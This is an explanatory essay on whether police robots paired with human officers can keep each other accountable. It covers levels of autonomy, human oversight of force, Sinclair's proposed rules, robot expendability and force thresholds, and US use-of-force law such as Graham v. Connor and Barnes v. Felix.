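# Pairing police robots with human officers: can each keep the other accountable?

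## What a human-robot police pair is and what accountability requires

A police robot is a machine with sensors and a body that police use to watch, move among, warn or use force on people. It can work beside a human officer or under an officer's remote control. Some proposals treat the pairing as a safeguard, a mutual check in which the officer can stop or report the robot and the robot can restrain or report the officer. These proposals concern robots that could use force, while the robots now on city streets mostly observe and warn. Popa (2026) reported in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the fifteen robots the Chinese city of Hangzhou put on traffic duty in May 2026 direct cars and spot violations but leave enforcement to human officers.

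A patrol officer arrives at a house on a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the boot of her car. The drone keeps a suitable distance from her without anyone steering it, and sends live video to a second officer at the police station, who can also use whatever tools the drone carries. This example comes from Sinclair (2018), *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, a law-review article about a near future in which robots can sense, process and act almost as well as people.

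Suppose the drone carries a Taser. A Taser is a less-lethal weapon, designed not to kill, though it sometimes does. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used one. If someone in that house is wrongly shocked, who is accountable depends first on how much the machine was doing by itself.

### Levels of autonomy

Sinclair sorts police robots into three levels. With a remotely operated robot, a person controls every action. The officer at the station would fly the drone through the hallway and fire the Taser. In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot of this type, a bomb-disposal machine with a pound of explosive attached, to kill a gunman.

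The drone in the domestic violence call is semi-autonomous. Its computer handles the flying, and a person decides whether to use force. Sinclair classifies robots mainly by who decides to use armed force and much less by who steers, so a drone that the officer at the house operates herself, with some help from its software, is also semi-autonomous. An autonomous robot acts without human input. It would fire when its own software classified a movement as an attack, and it could adjust its response as the scene changed.

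In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe autonomy as a spectrum, with several steps between full remote control and unsupervised patrol. They note that one robot may sit at different points for different tasks. A drone might fly to a house by itself, need a human to choose where it hovers, and then track a moving person automatically. A single label for the whole machine can therefore mislead. The level that matters for accountability is the robot's autonomy when it uses force.

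Writers on armed machines also ask whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. For example, a drone fires its Taser only after an officer at the station looks at the screen and presses a button. A human on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can interrupt it, so the drone fires unless the officer stops it. Remotely operated and semi-autonomous robots keep a human in the loop for any use of force, while an autonomous robot may have a human on the loop or no human at all.

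An officer needs time to interrupt a machine and may have very little. Joh points out that military robots save labour only when one person oversees many of them, and that someone responsible for dozens of split-second decisions can offer a veto at most. Some scholars cited by Isaacs and colleagues expect a single police officer to supervise dozens of robots. An officer who has two seconds to notice that one drone out of thirty is about to shock the wrong man is on the loop in name only. Requiring the officer's approval in advance is a stronger check, but if the drone's display marks the man as armed and the officer cannot tell how the software reached that conclusion, the approval adds little human judgement.

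Sinclair also distinguishes patrols by who is physically present. On a joint patrol, a robot works with at least one human partner, an officer at the scene, while on an independent patrol it has none. A remotely operated robot alone in a street is therefore on an independent patrol, even though an officer elsewhere controls its every movement. A patrol can change type as an incident develops. In Chula Vista, California, where police send camera drones to emergency calls, the drones reach the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average and ground units take 6.3, according to police records that Isaacs and colleagues report. If drones like these carried weapons, a check that relied on the human partner would be missing for more than two minutes of a typical serious call.

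### The remote operator and the partner at the scene

The human-robot pair in the domestic violence call includes two humans, and they are in very different positions.

The human partner and the drone's remote operator perceive different things. The partner has all five senses, so she can smell alcohol or hear a child crying behind a door when the drone's microphone does not pick it up. The operator probably has only sight and hearing, and the data link may add a delay. But the drone's sensors may be far sharper than human eyes and ears, and Sinclair thinks that courts might accept this as compensation for the missing senses. The operator can also ask the partner what is happening, which would often improve the decision. However, once the operator relies on her account, their views of the scene are no longer independent. This weakens the mutual check, because the operator will share her mistakes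 instead of catching them.

The risks also differ, because the man in the house can injure the partner but not the operator. Sinclair suggests that an operator out of danger may decide more slowly and carefully, although he adds that this advantage shrinks as the controls become more immersive. Isaacs and colleagues worry instead that an operator will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in the same room. They draw largely on writing about military drones, so their concern is reasonable but has not yet been shown to apply to police work.

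Distance also changes the legal position. A remote operator cannot claim self-defence, because nobody is threatening the operator, but can still use force to defend someone else, including the human officer on a joint patrol. Her presence is supposed to restrain the robot, but it also gives the operator a legal ground for using force that would not exist if the robot had gone in alone.

The two officers have different powers to stop the robot. The operator can cancel an action through the data link while the link works. The partner is a few steps away, but being close to the robot does not by itself let her control it. Sinclair mentions letting the human partner interrupt a robot's use of force as one way to compensate for unpredictable behaviour, but someone has to build that function in. Without it, she can only shout, radio the station or put herself in the way.

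The robot's check on the officer comes mainly from its camera. A drone that keeps its distance from its partner may well film her for much of the call. If she hits a man who is already in handcuffs, the operator can tell her to stop and report her, and the video may survive even if the operator does neither. Physically restraining her would require a very different machine, one strong enough to do it and with instructions about when an officer's force has become unlawful.

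### Four requirements of accountability

Accountability for a use of force requires four things. The act must be traceable to a person or an organisation, and there must be a reliable record from which to explain it. Someone independent must review the act, and someone must bear the consequences if it was wrong. A human officer can meet all four requirements in principle, though the record is often poor. A machine can keep a record and be inspected, but it cannot answer for the act or bear the consequences.

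Tracing responsibility for force is simple when the human officer uses it herself. It is nearly as simple with a remotely operated robot. In Dallas, the police chief, David Brown, made the decision. For an autonomous robot, Joh asks whether the blame should go to the robot, the manufacturer, the software engineer or the human operator, if there is one. Isaacs and colleagues explain that the answer can be hard to find because a robot's behaviour results from pieces of code, sometimes by different developers, interacting with each other, with the operator's instructions and with the data the robot is collecting. A log can show which drone fired and at what second, but there may still be a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sinclair expects this problem to grow as robots become more autonomous.

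Remote control can also make responsibility harder to trace. Several officers may watch the same video and share the decision to fire, and Isaacs and colleagues warn that each may then feel less personally responsible. They also acknowledge that a group in a quiet room may decide more calmly than one frightened officer, and they call for more study.

On the second requirement, the officer and the robot have nearly opposite strengths. An officer can give reasons, such as that the man reached for a drawer and she feared he had a gun. But she is reporting from memory, under stress, about conduct that could end her career. Joh notes that American courts have given considerable deference to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear turned out to be mistaken. A robot can store video, its position and the time of each command, none of which depends on anyone's memory, but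 it may not provide the reason for its actions. Joh argues that even people with access to an algorithm's source code may not know how it reached a decision. She gives the example of Google engineers who conceded that they did not fully understand RankBrain, a system used in the company's search engine.

Pairing looks most promising here because the robot's record can test the officer's account and the officer can describe what the camera missed. This works only if the robot was recording and the people whom the video might incriminate could not delete it. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police record the whole of each deployment, delete the video after a fixed period unless it relates to an investigation, and release certain videos to the public, including those of officers using force. But recording more of what the police do also means recording more of what other people do. The American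 Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, says drones should not record on the way to an emergency, since they film everyone they pass over. Even a complete video is filmed from a particular angle, so a drone hovering behind the officer may show her back clearly but not the hands of the man in front of her.

Neither member of the pair can independently review its own conduct, so someone else must do it. A reviewer can question an officer and confront her with other witnesses, and engineers can examine a robot, replay its data and run its software again. The officer is poorly placed to review her robot partner. She works for the department that chose it, took part in the incident, and may have had a chance to stop the harm herself, which gives her a reason to say that there was nothing to stop. The operator has much the same problem. Isaacs and colleagues propose keeping a robot's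 weapon locked until a supervisor has approved the use of force, and separately requiring an independent, public review after every use. The supervisor's approval is an internal control that might prevent a bad decision, but it does not replace an outsider's review afterwards.

The last requirement is a consequence for misconduct. An officer can lose her job, pay damages or go to prison. But Sinclair observes that criminal liability seldom gives victims relief even when the officer is human, and in civil cases qualified immunity protects American police from liability unless they violated a "clearly established" right. A robot has no salary, liberty or reputation to lose. A department can scrap it or rewrite its software, which may well prevent a repetition and is worth doing, but this neither helps the person it injured nor penalizes anyone for the mistake. Any real consequence has to fall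 on the operator, the partner, the department or the manufacturer, and the law has to establish which.

A second party could therefore help a great deal or hardly at all. In one version of the house example, the partner strikes the handcuffed man and writes in her report that he attacked her. An outside body sees that the drone's video contradicts the report, and she loses her job. The robot has supplied the record that the officer lacked, and the officer is a person who can face consequences. In another version, the drone shocks the woman who called the police. The partner had a stop button but didn't press it because she assumed that the drone's sensors had picked up something she had missed. The operator assumed that the partner, who was closer, would intervene if anything looked wrong. The department blames the software, and the manufacturer blames the department's settings.

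The central question about these pairs is whether one partner supplies the accountability the other lacks, or whether both escape it. Few researchers have tested this on an actual human-robot police pair. Most of the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as laboratory experiments with automated advice and studies of body cameras and of human officers who work together.

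## The proposals for a human partner

Sinclair proposes five rules for American police. The first concerns surveillance, and the next three cover where robots may patrol, who must accompany them and how they may use force. His rules on force follow the principle that the more a machine decides for itself, the less deadly its weapons should be. A drone that an officer controls could carry a gun, but one that chooses its own targets could carry at most something like a Taser or pepper spray. The fifth rule would make a police department liable, even if it was not at fault, when its autonomous robot wrongly kills or seriously injures someone.

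### Where robots may patrol

Sinclair's second rule would require any robot patrolling the streets to have a human partner. He makes an exception for limited tasks such as analysing a crime scene, as long as a human supervises on the spot.

One reason is trust. Community policing depends on officers getting to know residents, and he expects people to find this harder with a robot. His evidence is indirect. Research on foot patrols suggests that officers in cars keep order less effectively than officers who walk a neighbourhood and know it, and he infers that a robot would do worse still. But he acknowledges that people tend to treat machines as if they were human, which might help them form a relationship with a robot.

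A partnership would also let the officer and the robot each do what they do best. The robot could scan a dark street with a thermal camera for hours while the officer talks to a frightened witness. This would work only if they can communicate and the officer can predict what the robot will do.

His remaining reason is that the technology is immature. When he wrote, federal guidelines required police drones to stay within their operator's sight. He thought the advantages of police robots were too great for this restriction to last, but he welcomed it because the machines were not yet predictable enough. This argument for a partner weakens as robots improve. The arguments from trust and from the division of labour will last longer, but an officer could satisfy both by spending the whole patrol talking to residents, without watching the robot.

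The rule may also have a gap, because it covers patrols, which Sinclair distinguishes from responses to particular incidents. He doesn't discuss what would happen if police sent an armed drone ahead of officers to an emergency call, as Chula Vista does with camera drones. The rules on force would presumably stop the drone from firing before a partner arrived.

### What force robots may use

The third rule would ban all force from what Sinclair calls "operational" devices, large drones that circle a city for hours and help commanders decide where to send officers. He contrasts them with "tactical" devices, which work at street level. He wants to prevent American police from launching the kind of drone strike that the military used in Afghanistan, with a Predator overhead and no officers on the ground. But the rule would not apply to the Switchblade, a small military drone that carries an explosive,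 because it would count as tactical. The Switchblade is about two feet long and fits in the boot of a car, and an officer could assemble and launch it within minutes.

The fourth rule therefore covers force at street level, and what it allows depends on who decides to use it. If a human operator decides, a remotely operated or semi-autonomous robot on a joint patrol could use any force that the law allows an officer, including deadly force. Sinclair suggests that a court judging whether the force was reasonable could consider how well the operator had coordinated with the robot's human partner.

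Under Sinclair's proposal, a robot that decides for itself whether to use force could use only less-lethal weapons, and only when working "in conjunction with a human". He doesn't specify how close or how attentive this human must be. He assumes that the robot's judgement at the scene is at least as good as a patrol officer's, which was not true of any robot in 2018. Its software would take into account whether the person was armed and obeying orders, who else was present, how far away the nearest police or medical unit was, and whether force might further injure someone already incapacitated. Sinclair thinks engineers could program this relatively easily, which seems optimistic because the police and a person's lawyer often disagree about whether the person was obeying orders.

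Sinclair would bar autonomous robots from carrying firearms or any other weapons designed to kill. He admits that the ban may rest more on policy than on law, since American courts are reluctant to classify force as deadly or non-deadly by the weapon used. He thinks a court applying the current constitutional test could find a sufficiently advanced robot's use of deadly force reasonable. He considers that test too permissive here and proposes a stricter one, under which police could deploy such a robot only if the benefit to society outweighed the risk. The ban would last only until the technology matured and the public accepted it.

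### The two safeguards

Sinclair takes his safeguards from Alan Schuller, a scholar of autonomous weapons in war, who argued that restrictions on a machine can compensate for weaknesses in its performance. Sinclair's examples are limiting the robot's weapons, giving its human partner a way to interrupt its use of force, and biasing it towards inaction. A robot with this bias does nothing unless the situation strictly meets every criterion for force. When the criteria include holding a knife, for example, the robot does not fire at a clearly violent man if its software cannot determine whether he is holding a knife or a phone.

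Both safeguards reduce the chance that a robot will use force when it shouldn't, but neither helps when the robot fails to use force that it should, for example to stop a man from strangling his wife. The partner's interrupt button can stop the robot but can't make it act. However, an officer in the room can intervene herself, so the bias towards inaction is less dangerous on a joint patrol than when the robot patrols alone.

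The safeguards are also optional. Sinclair offers them as examples of what might make an autonomous robot's force reasonable, and none of his five rules requires them. A department could follow every rule and still give the partner no way to interrupt the robot.

### Partners that help more than they check

Some people who work with police imagine a closer partnership than Sinclair does, but with less checking. In *How teleoperated robotics will change patrol response*, English describes an officer driving to a school shooting with a humanoid robot in the passenger seat. A second officer at the police station puts on goggles and sensory gear to control the robot, which finds the gunman, disarms and restrains him, and then returns to the car.

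This is a joint patrol with a remotely operated robot, so it would fit within Sinclair's rules. English, an acting police captain in Chula Vista, presents it as a possible future, not a prediction. He says that robots should complement officers and that they still require human judgement. But he doesn't discuss what the officer at the school should do if his colleague misuses the robot. To improve accountability, he recommends that departments publish statistics and policies, build online dashboards and give live demonstrations. The public could learn from these how often police use the robot, but not necessarily that its operator had broken a suspect's arm for no reason.

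Researchers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, writing in Domestic Preparedness, imagine a software partner instead of a robot. Their "digital police officer" scans drone video, finds a man who matches a robbery suspect's description and prompts the human officer to decide whether to pursue him. It shows her the video and the basis for its confidence in the match. The researchers argue that the human and the machine should not have equal authority in police work.

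Explaining a recommendation makes it easier to check, but it takes time. In the scenario, the officer has to let the software drive while she studies the video, which she could not do with a man running towards her. The researchers also want a machine teammate to take as little work as possible to manage and to learn its partner's preferences. These are sensible aims for an assistant, but they conflict with oversight. An officer who rarely needs to monitor the software will be less practised at noticing its mistakes, and software that has learned her preferences may be less likely to challenge her.

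### The robot as a witness against the officer

Sinclair's rules give humans power over the robot but give the robot none over humans. When listing the benefits of police robots earlier in the article, he suggests that a robot on a joint patrol could provide "ostensibly neutral and objective" evidence of an officer's misconduct, much as a body camera might. But his rules don't require the robot to record its partner or the department to give the recording to anyone, and they don't give the robot any way to stop its partner.

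Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea further for soldiers. He argued that an autonomous machine in a team with soldiers could independently and objectively monitor the ethical conduct of everyone on the battlefield and report any violations it observed. He added that its presence alone might lead soldiers to commit fewer violations.

Arkin wrote in The World (2013) that combat often moves too fast for people to make fully informed and rational decisions about lethal force, and that a report by the Surgeon General had documented ethical violations by soldiers. Soldiers may also fail to report each other. In a survey of American troops, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Their answers may not match what troops actually do, but they explain the appeal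 of a robot witness, which has no friends in the unit. The people who program the robot or receive its reports may have friends there, however, so its independence depends on them.

This argument is harder to apply to the police. As Sinclair explains, the laws of war allow soldiers to attack a person because he is an enemy combatant, but the legality of police force nearly always depends on what the person is doing. A robot judging whether an officer was right to push a man to the ground might therefore need to know what the man did a few seconds earlier and what the officer knew about him.

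According to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, Arkin himself said that giving machines human moral reasoning in the near future was "not possible". He preferred to use them in narrow situations, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, where engineers could define the right actions in advance. Engineers couldn't do that for a domestic violence call. But a robot could film the whole call without understanding misconduct and leave the judgement to a human reviewer.

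The reviewer must then receive the recording. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, recommends legislation requiring police to record the outcome of incidents involving patrol robots, including any enforcement action, and disclose it to oversight bodies, policymakers or the public. This could get information to an outsider, which Sinclair's rules provide no way to do. However, a form stating that the robot attended a call and the police arrested a man would not reveal that an officer had hit him, so the reviewer would also need the video.

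### When the robot refuses

Arkin also worked on software that restrains the robot itself. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe a component that applies ethical constraints to the robot's use of lethal force. When the component intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning software so that the robot can form a new plan, and it warns the operator of a possible violation. Similar software in a police robot might warn an operator who was about to fire unlawfully.

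The operator might disagree with the warning, and sometimes the operator would be right. An interview published by HistoryNet suggests building an override into military robots in case they refuse an order, perhaps a "two-key switch", with responsibility for the action passing to whoever uses it. If two officers held the keys, neither alone could force the robot to fire, and a log could show that both had insisted. This would be a check on the operator but not on the partner at the scene, who could still fire her own gun without the robot's approval.

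### What a mutual check requires

Together, these proposals suggest a pair in which the officer can stop the robot and the robot can report the officer. Whoever does the checking needs to see and understand the act. To prevent harm, they also need time to respond and the power to stop the act. For harm to be dealt with afterwards, they need to be able to report it to someone independent and be believed. The table shows what each proposal contributes.

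| Requirement | Officer checking the robot | Robot checking the officer |
|---|---|---|
| See the act | Sinclair puts a partner at the scene, though she may be looking elsewhere | Sinclair and Arkin rely on the robot's sensors, which may not cover her |
| Understand it | Domestic Preparedness has software that explains its recommendations | No proposal provides this; a human reviewer can judge the recording |
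| Have time | Sinclair's bias towards inaction may help, but he sets no minimum delay | No proposal provides time to prevent harm; a recording can be reviewed later |
| Be able to stop it | Sinclair suggests an interrupt function but does not require one | No proposal provides this; HistoryNet covers only a robot refusing an order |
| Report it to someone independent | The Policing Project recommends disclosure of robot incidents | Arkin has the robot report violations; the Policing Project could provide an outside recipient |
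| Be believed | No proposal provides this | Sinclair expects the evidence to appear neutral |

The officer has the stronger check in principle, but its main weakness is that the officer may not have time to use it. A bias towards inaction makes the robot wait until the situation meets every criterion, and then it could fire at once. To give the officer a chance to interrupt, engineers would have to add a pause and some signal that the robot was about to use force. A two-second pause could be fatal to someone who is being stabbed, though it might be harmless when a man is standing still with his hands up.

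She may also have trouble being believed. Suppose a robot shocks a man and logs that he was attacking, but she says he was reaching for his glasses. Her department may not want to hear that its robot is unsafe. If the only video comes from the robot, she needs an investigator who will examine how the software classified the movement and not simply accept the log. Otherwise the log could discredit the person who is supposed to be checking the robot.

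The robot's check on the officer is weak for a different reason, which is that the robot cannot stop her. Designers could presumably give it that power, since the robot in English's scenario can already disarm and restrain a gunman. But if its software made the decision, it might mistakenly restrain an officer who was saving someone's life. If a remote operator made the decision, one officer would be checking another through a machine, and the operator might be as reluctant to act against a colleague as the soldiers in the survey were to report one. If the robot can only report, it can protect the man in handcuffs only if the officer expects to face consequences when it reports her.

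## What the robot's expendability changes

A robot is expendable, in that losing it costs money but kills no one, so it does not have to shoot first to protect itself. This could give its human partner more time to interrupt it.

### Why a robot can wait

Suppose the man in the domestic violence call is standing at the end of a dark hallway with something in his hand. If an officer goes in first and the object is a gun, she could die in the second it takes her to make sure. A robot could approach him, switch on a light, ask him to put the object down and wait for an answer. If he shot at it, the police would know that he had a gun, and only the robot would be damaged. Sinclair points out that robots withstand damage better than people, so it might keep working. All of this assumes that the robot has no experiences or interests of its own. If it did, it would not be expendable in the same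 way, however cheap it was to replace.

Welinder argues in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* that robots can make a threat less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force. In 2014, a man with a gun barricaded himself in a motel room in Albuquerque. Police sent in a robot that released chemical munitions, and he surrendered. Sinclair cites a press report of a similar case in Virginia, where two drones helped police capture an armed suspect they would probably have shot otherwise.

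These are single incidents, and nobody can be sure what the officers would have done without the robots. An expendable robot allows officers to be patient but does not guarantee that they will be, since the Dallas police had one in 2016 and used it to kill.

Joh asks in *Policing Police Robots* whether courts that defer to frightened officers should accept a narrower range of reasons for force from a robot, since it feels no fear. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives a firmer answer about remotely operated robots in a 2018 A&E interview, *Robot Cops Are Coming Soon. How Much Power Will They Have?* He says that police often "get a pass" for using force because they or the public were at risk, but he thinks the bar should be much higher if the officer isn't there.

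### Self-defence and the defence of others

American police may use deadly force against someone who threatens the officer or others with serious physical harm. Sinclair thinks that neither an autonomous robot nor a remote operator can claim self-defence. Joh argues that if robots are merely property, they should not defend themselves against human attack, because life comes before property in law. But she thinks courts may not see them that way. She considers allowing a robot to use proportionate, nonlethal force to save itself from destruction, perhaps only after a human has authorised it.

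Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) argue in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a robot has no right to preserve itself, so a person who reasonably believes it is about to injure them may destroy it, even if the threat is fairly minor. They also think courts should make allowances for people who misunderstand what a robot is doing, because few people have much experience of robots. The man in the hallway might therefore be entitled to smash a robot that is not allowed to hurt him to save itself. He would presumably find this harder to argue if the robot had identified itself and told him he was under arrest.

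Police do not have to wait just because they can no longer claim self-defence. The Fourth Amendment, the part of the American constitution that governs police use of force, does not require them to exhaust every reasonable option before using deadly force, according to Police1, a website for police officers. The ACLU describes a stricter test, under which lethal force must be "a reasonable last resort", and says that the weapon generally makes no difference. Wanebo (2019) regards a remotely controlled robot as an extension of the officer who controls it, but still argues that the current constitutional standard is inadequate when police use lethal force remotely.

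Police training has a similar gap. Police Chief Magazine's *Considering the Remote Use of Force via Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* explains that departments based their guidelines on laws and court decisions that assume an officer is physically present. A department that wants its robots to be more patient than its officers would therefore have to write that into its own policy.

The robot's expendability removes only the danger to the officer it replaces, so it does not affect the case for using force in defence of others. If the man is pointing a gun at his wife, sending in a robot alone does not reduce the danger to her, and its operator has the same grounds for shooting as an officer would. Sinclair also treats force against a dangerous fleeing suspect as a form of defence of others, because the suspect may go on to hurt someone.

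### How a partner brings the danger back

A simple calculation shows what this means for a joint patrol. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Let p be the probability that the man is about to make a deadly attack. Let V be the harm that force would prevent if he is, and S the harm that force would do to him if he isn't. The expected harm of waiting is p × V. The expected harm of using force is (1 − p) × S, because this simple version counts force as harmful only when it is a mistake. Force is therefore justified when p × V > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p > S/(V + S). The table sets S at 1, for the suspect's death.

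| Who the attack would endanger | V | Probability above which deadly force is justified |
|---|---|---|
| An officer in the open | 1 | 0.50 |
| A robot alone | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| A robot and a partner in the open | 1 | 0.50 |
| A robot and a partner behind cover | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Suppose there seems to be a 60% chance that a man in a hallway is about to shoot. An officer facing him may fire, but a robot on its own must wait, and three seconds later its camera may show that he is holding a phone. If a human partner is standing beside the robot, the threshold for firing falls back to 50% and the robot may fire at once, because the partner isn't expendable and the danger to her can justify force.

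Sinclair's rules would make this the normal situation. They require a human partner on patrol, which largely excludes the case in which the robot has most reason to wait. A policy that San Francisco adopted in 2022 would have had a similar effect. According to FindLaw, a legal information website, the draft allowed police to use robots with deadly force when there was an imminent risk of death to "members of the public or officers" that outweighed any other force option. Under that wording, danger to an officer standing near the robot could have counted in favour of killing the suspect. The city's supervisors reversed their decision within a week.

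The formula is too permissive in that it ignores harm to a suspect who really is attacking. It would allow police to kill a man to save a robot if they were certain he was about to destroy it. Joh's principle that life comes before property would forbid this no matter how certain they were.

Less-lethal weapons change the result by reducing S. If being shocked with a Taser is 0.05 times as bad as being killed, and the Taser reliably stops an attack, a robot alone may fire it when p is above 0.83. With a partner in the open, it may fire when p is above about 0.05. This may help to explain a disagreement that the Policing Project reports. Some people think robots could save lives by letting officers use less-lethal weapons from a safe distance, while opponents think arming robots could increase the use of force overall. Both could be right if police shot fewer people but shocked many more.

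### Keeping the partner out of danger

Taking cover would make the partner safer, but it could also make it harder for her to watch the robot, as she is supposed to. If a wall halves the danger to her, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the robot in the hallway has to wait after all. But from behind the wall, she may see only what the robot's camera shows her, so she will tend to share its mistakes and may notice them too late to interrupt. She would be safer still at the end of the street, but she could hardly check the robot from there.

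The robot could also protect her without using force, by standing in the doorway as a shield while she talks to the man from behind it. If the shield stopped nine bullets out of ten, V would fall to about 0.1 and the threshold for deadly force would rise to 0.91, and she would still be close enough to see what was happening. This is probably the best use of expendability on a joint patrol, because a robot that only blocks bullets doesn't need a weapon. But the shield works only if it is in the right place when the man fires, and it does not protect his wife in the next room. The partner also still has her own gun and can claim self-defence if she uses it.

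A department could also require the human partner to retreat, if she safely can, before the robot uses force to protect her. Her presence would then justify force only when she could not retreat safely. But she would be leaving when it was most important for her to watch the robot.

### Whether distance encourages force

The argument so far depends on people being more patient when they are safe. Alexandra Breshears, a legal scholar whom Sinclair cites, claims instead that "distance makes an actor more likely to use force".

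An article on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, supports her view with research by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He asked people about versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five workmen from a runaway trolley. 31% said they would kill the person if they had to push them off a footbridge, compared with 59% if they could use a switch and 63% if they could use a switch from far away. The article infers that police might use more force through a robot than they would in person. It adds that the robot's operator may still be frightened and under stress.

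This is weak evidence about distance. Almost all of the increase came from replacing the push with a switch, and being far away added only four percentage points. An officer with a gun can already kill by moving one finger, so a remote control changes much less for her. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions, and a comment published with the article points out that the decider in the trolley problem is not in danger. Sending a robot removes the pressure to shoot before being shot, and the experiments didn't measure that effect.

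Kristian (2020), in *Bad Cop, No Robot*, thinks an expendable robot could make police either less or more likely to use force. Officers who are safe may have less reason to escalate, but force that is safer for them is also easier to use. A robot could also make the suspect more or less frightened, and so more or less likely to fight or run.

She also worries about how often police will use robots. American police created SWAT teams, their heavily armed special units, mainly for hostage-taking, barricades and violent riots, but by 2020 fewer than one in ten SWAT raids involved such emergencies. If police expand their use of robots in the same way, they could use more force in total even if a robot used less force than an officer would on any given call. In that case, Breshears could be wrong about the individual operator even though the people who fear more force overall are right.

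### A machine with nothing to lose

An officer's fear of dying can make her too quick to shoot, but her fear of prison can make her more careful. A robot has neither fear. It has no life to protect, so it can wait, and for much the same reason nobody can deter it with threats.

This is less of a problem when a human controls the robot. The operator is out of danger but can still lose their job or their freedom. An autonomous robot may leave a responsibility gap, or what Calo calls "victims without perpetrators", because criminal law generally requires intent.

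Even if an autonomous robot never breaks rules out of anger, fear or temptation, as people do, the people who design, buy and configure it still need deterring. A robot programmed to wait until p exceeds 0.99 will wait, but somebody has to choose that threshold and write the software that estimates p. If the software outputs near-certainty whenever it detects a dark object in a man's hand, the robot will follow its rule and shoot people holding phones. Kristian expects that manufacturers, programmers and operators will all obtain protection from liability in brutality cases unless legislators prevent it. The robot's human partner could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system over which she had little control.

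The robot's expendability also strengthens its check on the officer in one way and weakens it in another. She cannot frighten it into keeping quiet, as she might a junior colleague, but she can destroy it. If she hits a handcuffed man and then smashes the robot's camera, she can blame him for the damage, and a department that regards the robot as cheap equipment may not investigate very hard. If the robot sent its video to an outside body as it recorded, destroying the robot would no longer destroy the evidence. The department would also have to treat the unexplained loss of a robot as a possible attempt to destroy evidence, even if the robot was worth little.

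### Whether police can afford to lose robots

Police robots range from fairly cheap to expensive. Sinclair cites a report that police in Miami Beach bought two drones for $17,000. In 2023 the New York Police Department signed a contract worth an estimated $750,000 to bring back Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. An earlier contract for Spot was worth $94,000.

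These prices make little difference to the moral argument. If a life is worth $9.4 million, a $94,000 robot has the value of 0.01 used in the table. Even if a single robot cost the whole $750,000, V would be only 0.08 and the threshold would be 0.93. But the price may well affect whether police treat the robot as expendable. A department with one expensive robot may hesitate to send it towards a gunman, or may ask for software that makes the robot protect itself.

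Legislators could make robots less expendable too, and laws protecting police dogs suggest how. A police department can replace a dog, but a federal law passed in 2000 allows up to ten years in prison for killing one, Police Magazine reports. The Florida Senate has considered a bill that would make violently resisting a working police dog or horse a third-degree felony. Kansas law requires restitution to include the cost of replacing the animal and training its successor, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department (2024). Joh describes a lively debate about whether to criminalise cruelty to robots as well. Concern grew in 2015 after someone dismembered Hitchbot, a hitchhiking robot.

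Extending the prison sentences to police robots could undo some of the benefit of their expendability. American courts judge police use of force partly by the severity of the suspected offence and whether the suspect is resisting. If breaking a robot became a serious felony, police would have a stronger case for using force against the man in the hallway, even if he had endangered nobody. Making him pay for the damage, as Kansas does with dogs, would avoid much of this problem because it treats the loss as financial.

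Zhu and colleagues recommend that robotics companies publicly state that a person's physical safety always matters more than a robot's when the two conflict, even if the person destroys the robot. A police department could adopt the same principle and forbid its officers and its software from using force merely to save a robot. The department would still need a separate rule for the robot's human partner.

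## Who answers in law when the pair does harm

Suppose a police robot fires its Taser at a man who is holding only a phone, and he falls down the stairs and suffers a permanent brain injury. His legal options depend on who decided to fire. His claim against the officer beside the robot is strongest if she ordered the shock, weaker if she approved the robot's proposal to fire, and weakest if the robot fired by itself and she didn't press the stop button in time.

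### The officer gave the order

If the officer ordered the shock, the robot makes little difference. The man can sue her under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against any person who violates someone's constitutional rights while using government power.

Courts would judge her by the test in *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer thought this was suspicious and stopped him, and police injured him before learning that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court held that police force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Judges look mainly at how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. A reasonable officer can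 be mistaken, so the man doesn't win merely by showing that he was holding a phone.

The result may also depend on how much of the encounter a court considers. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired into the car without being able to see inside, and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and told courts to consider any relevant earlier events as well. It did not decide whether creating the danger, for example by jumping onto the car, counts against an officer.

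This wider view could help the man in the hallway. A court could consider whether the robot had warned him, whether the officer was behind cover and whether she could have let the robot wait. The robot's recording would make these facts easier to establish. But if she sent the robot at him so fast that he panicked and raised his phone, his case might depend on the question the Court left open.

Considering the whole encounter doesn't guarantee a different result either. The officer in *Barnes* won again when the case went back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the decision, although in 2024 he had written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter. *Qualified Immunity,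 On Remand* (2025), a summary on the legal blog 600 Camp, explains that the court now took into account that Barnes had ignored commands and tried to drive off on a busy freeway.

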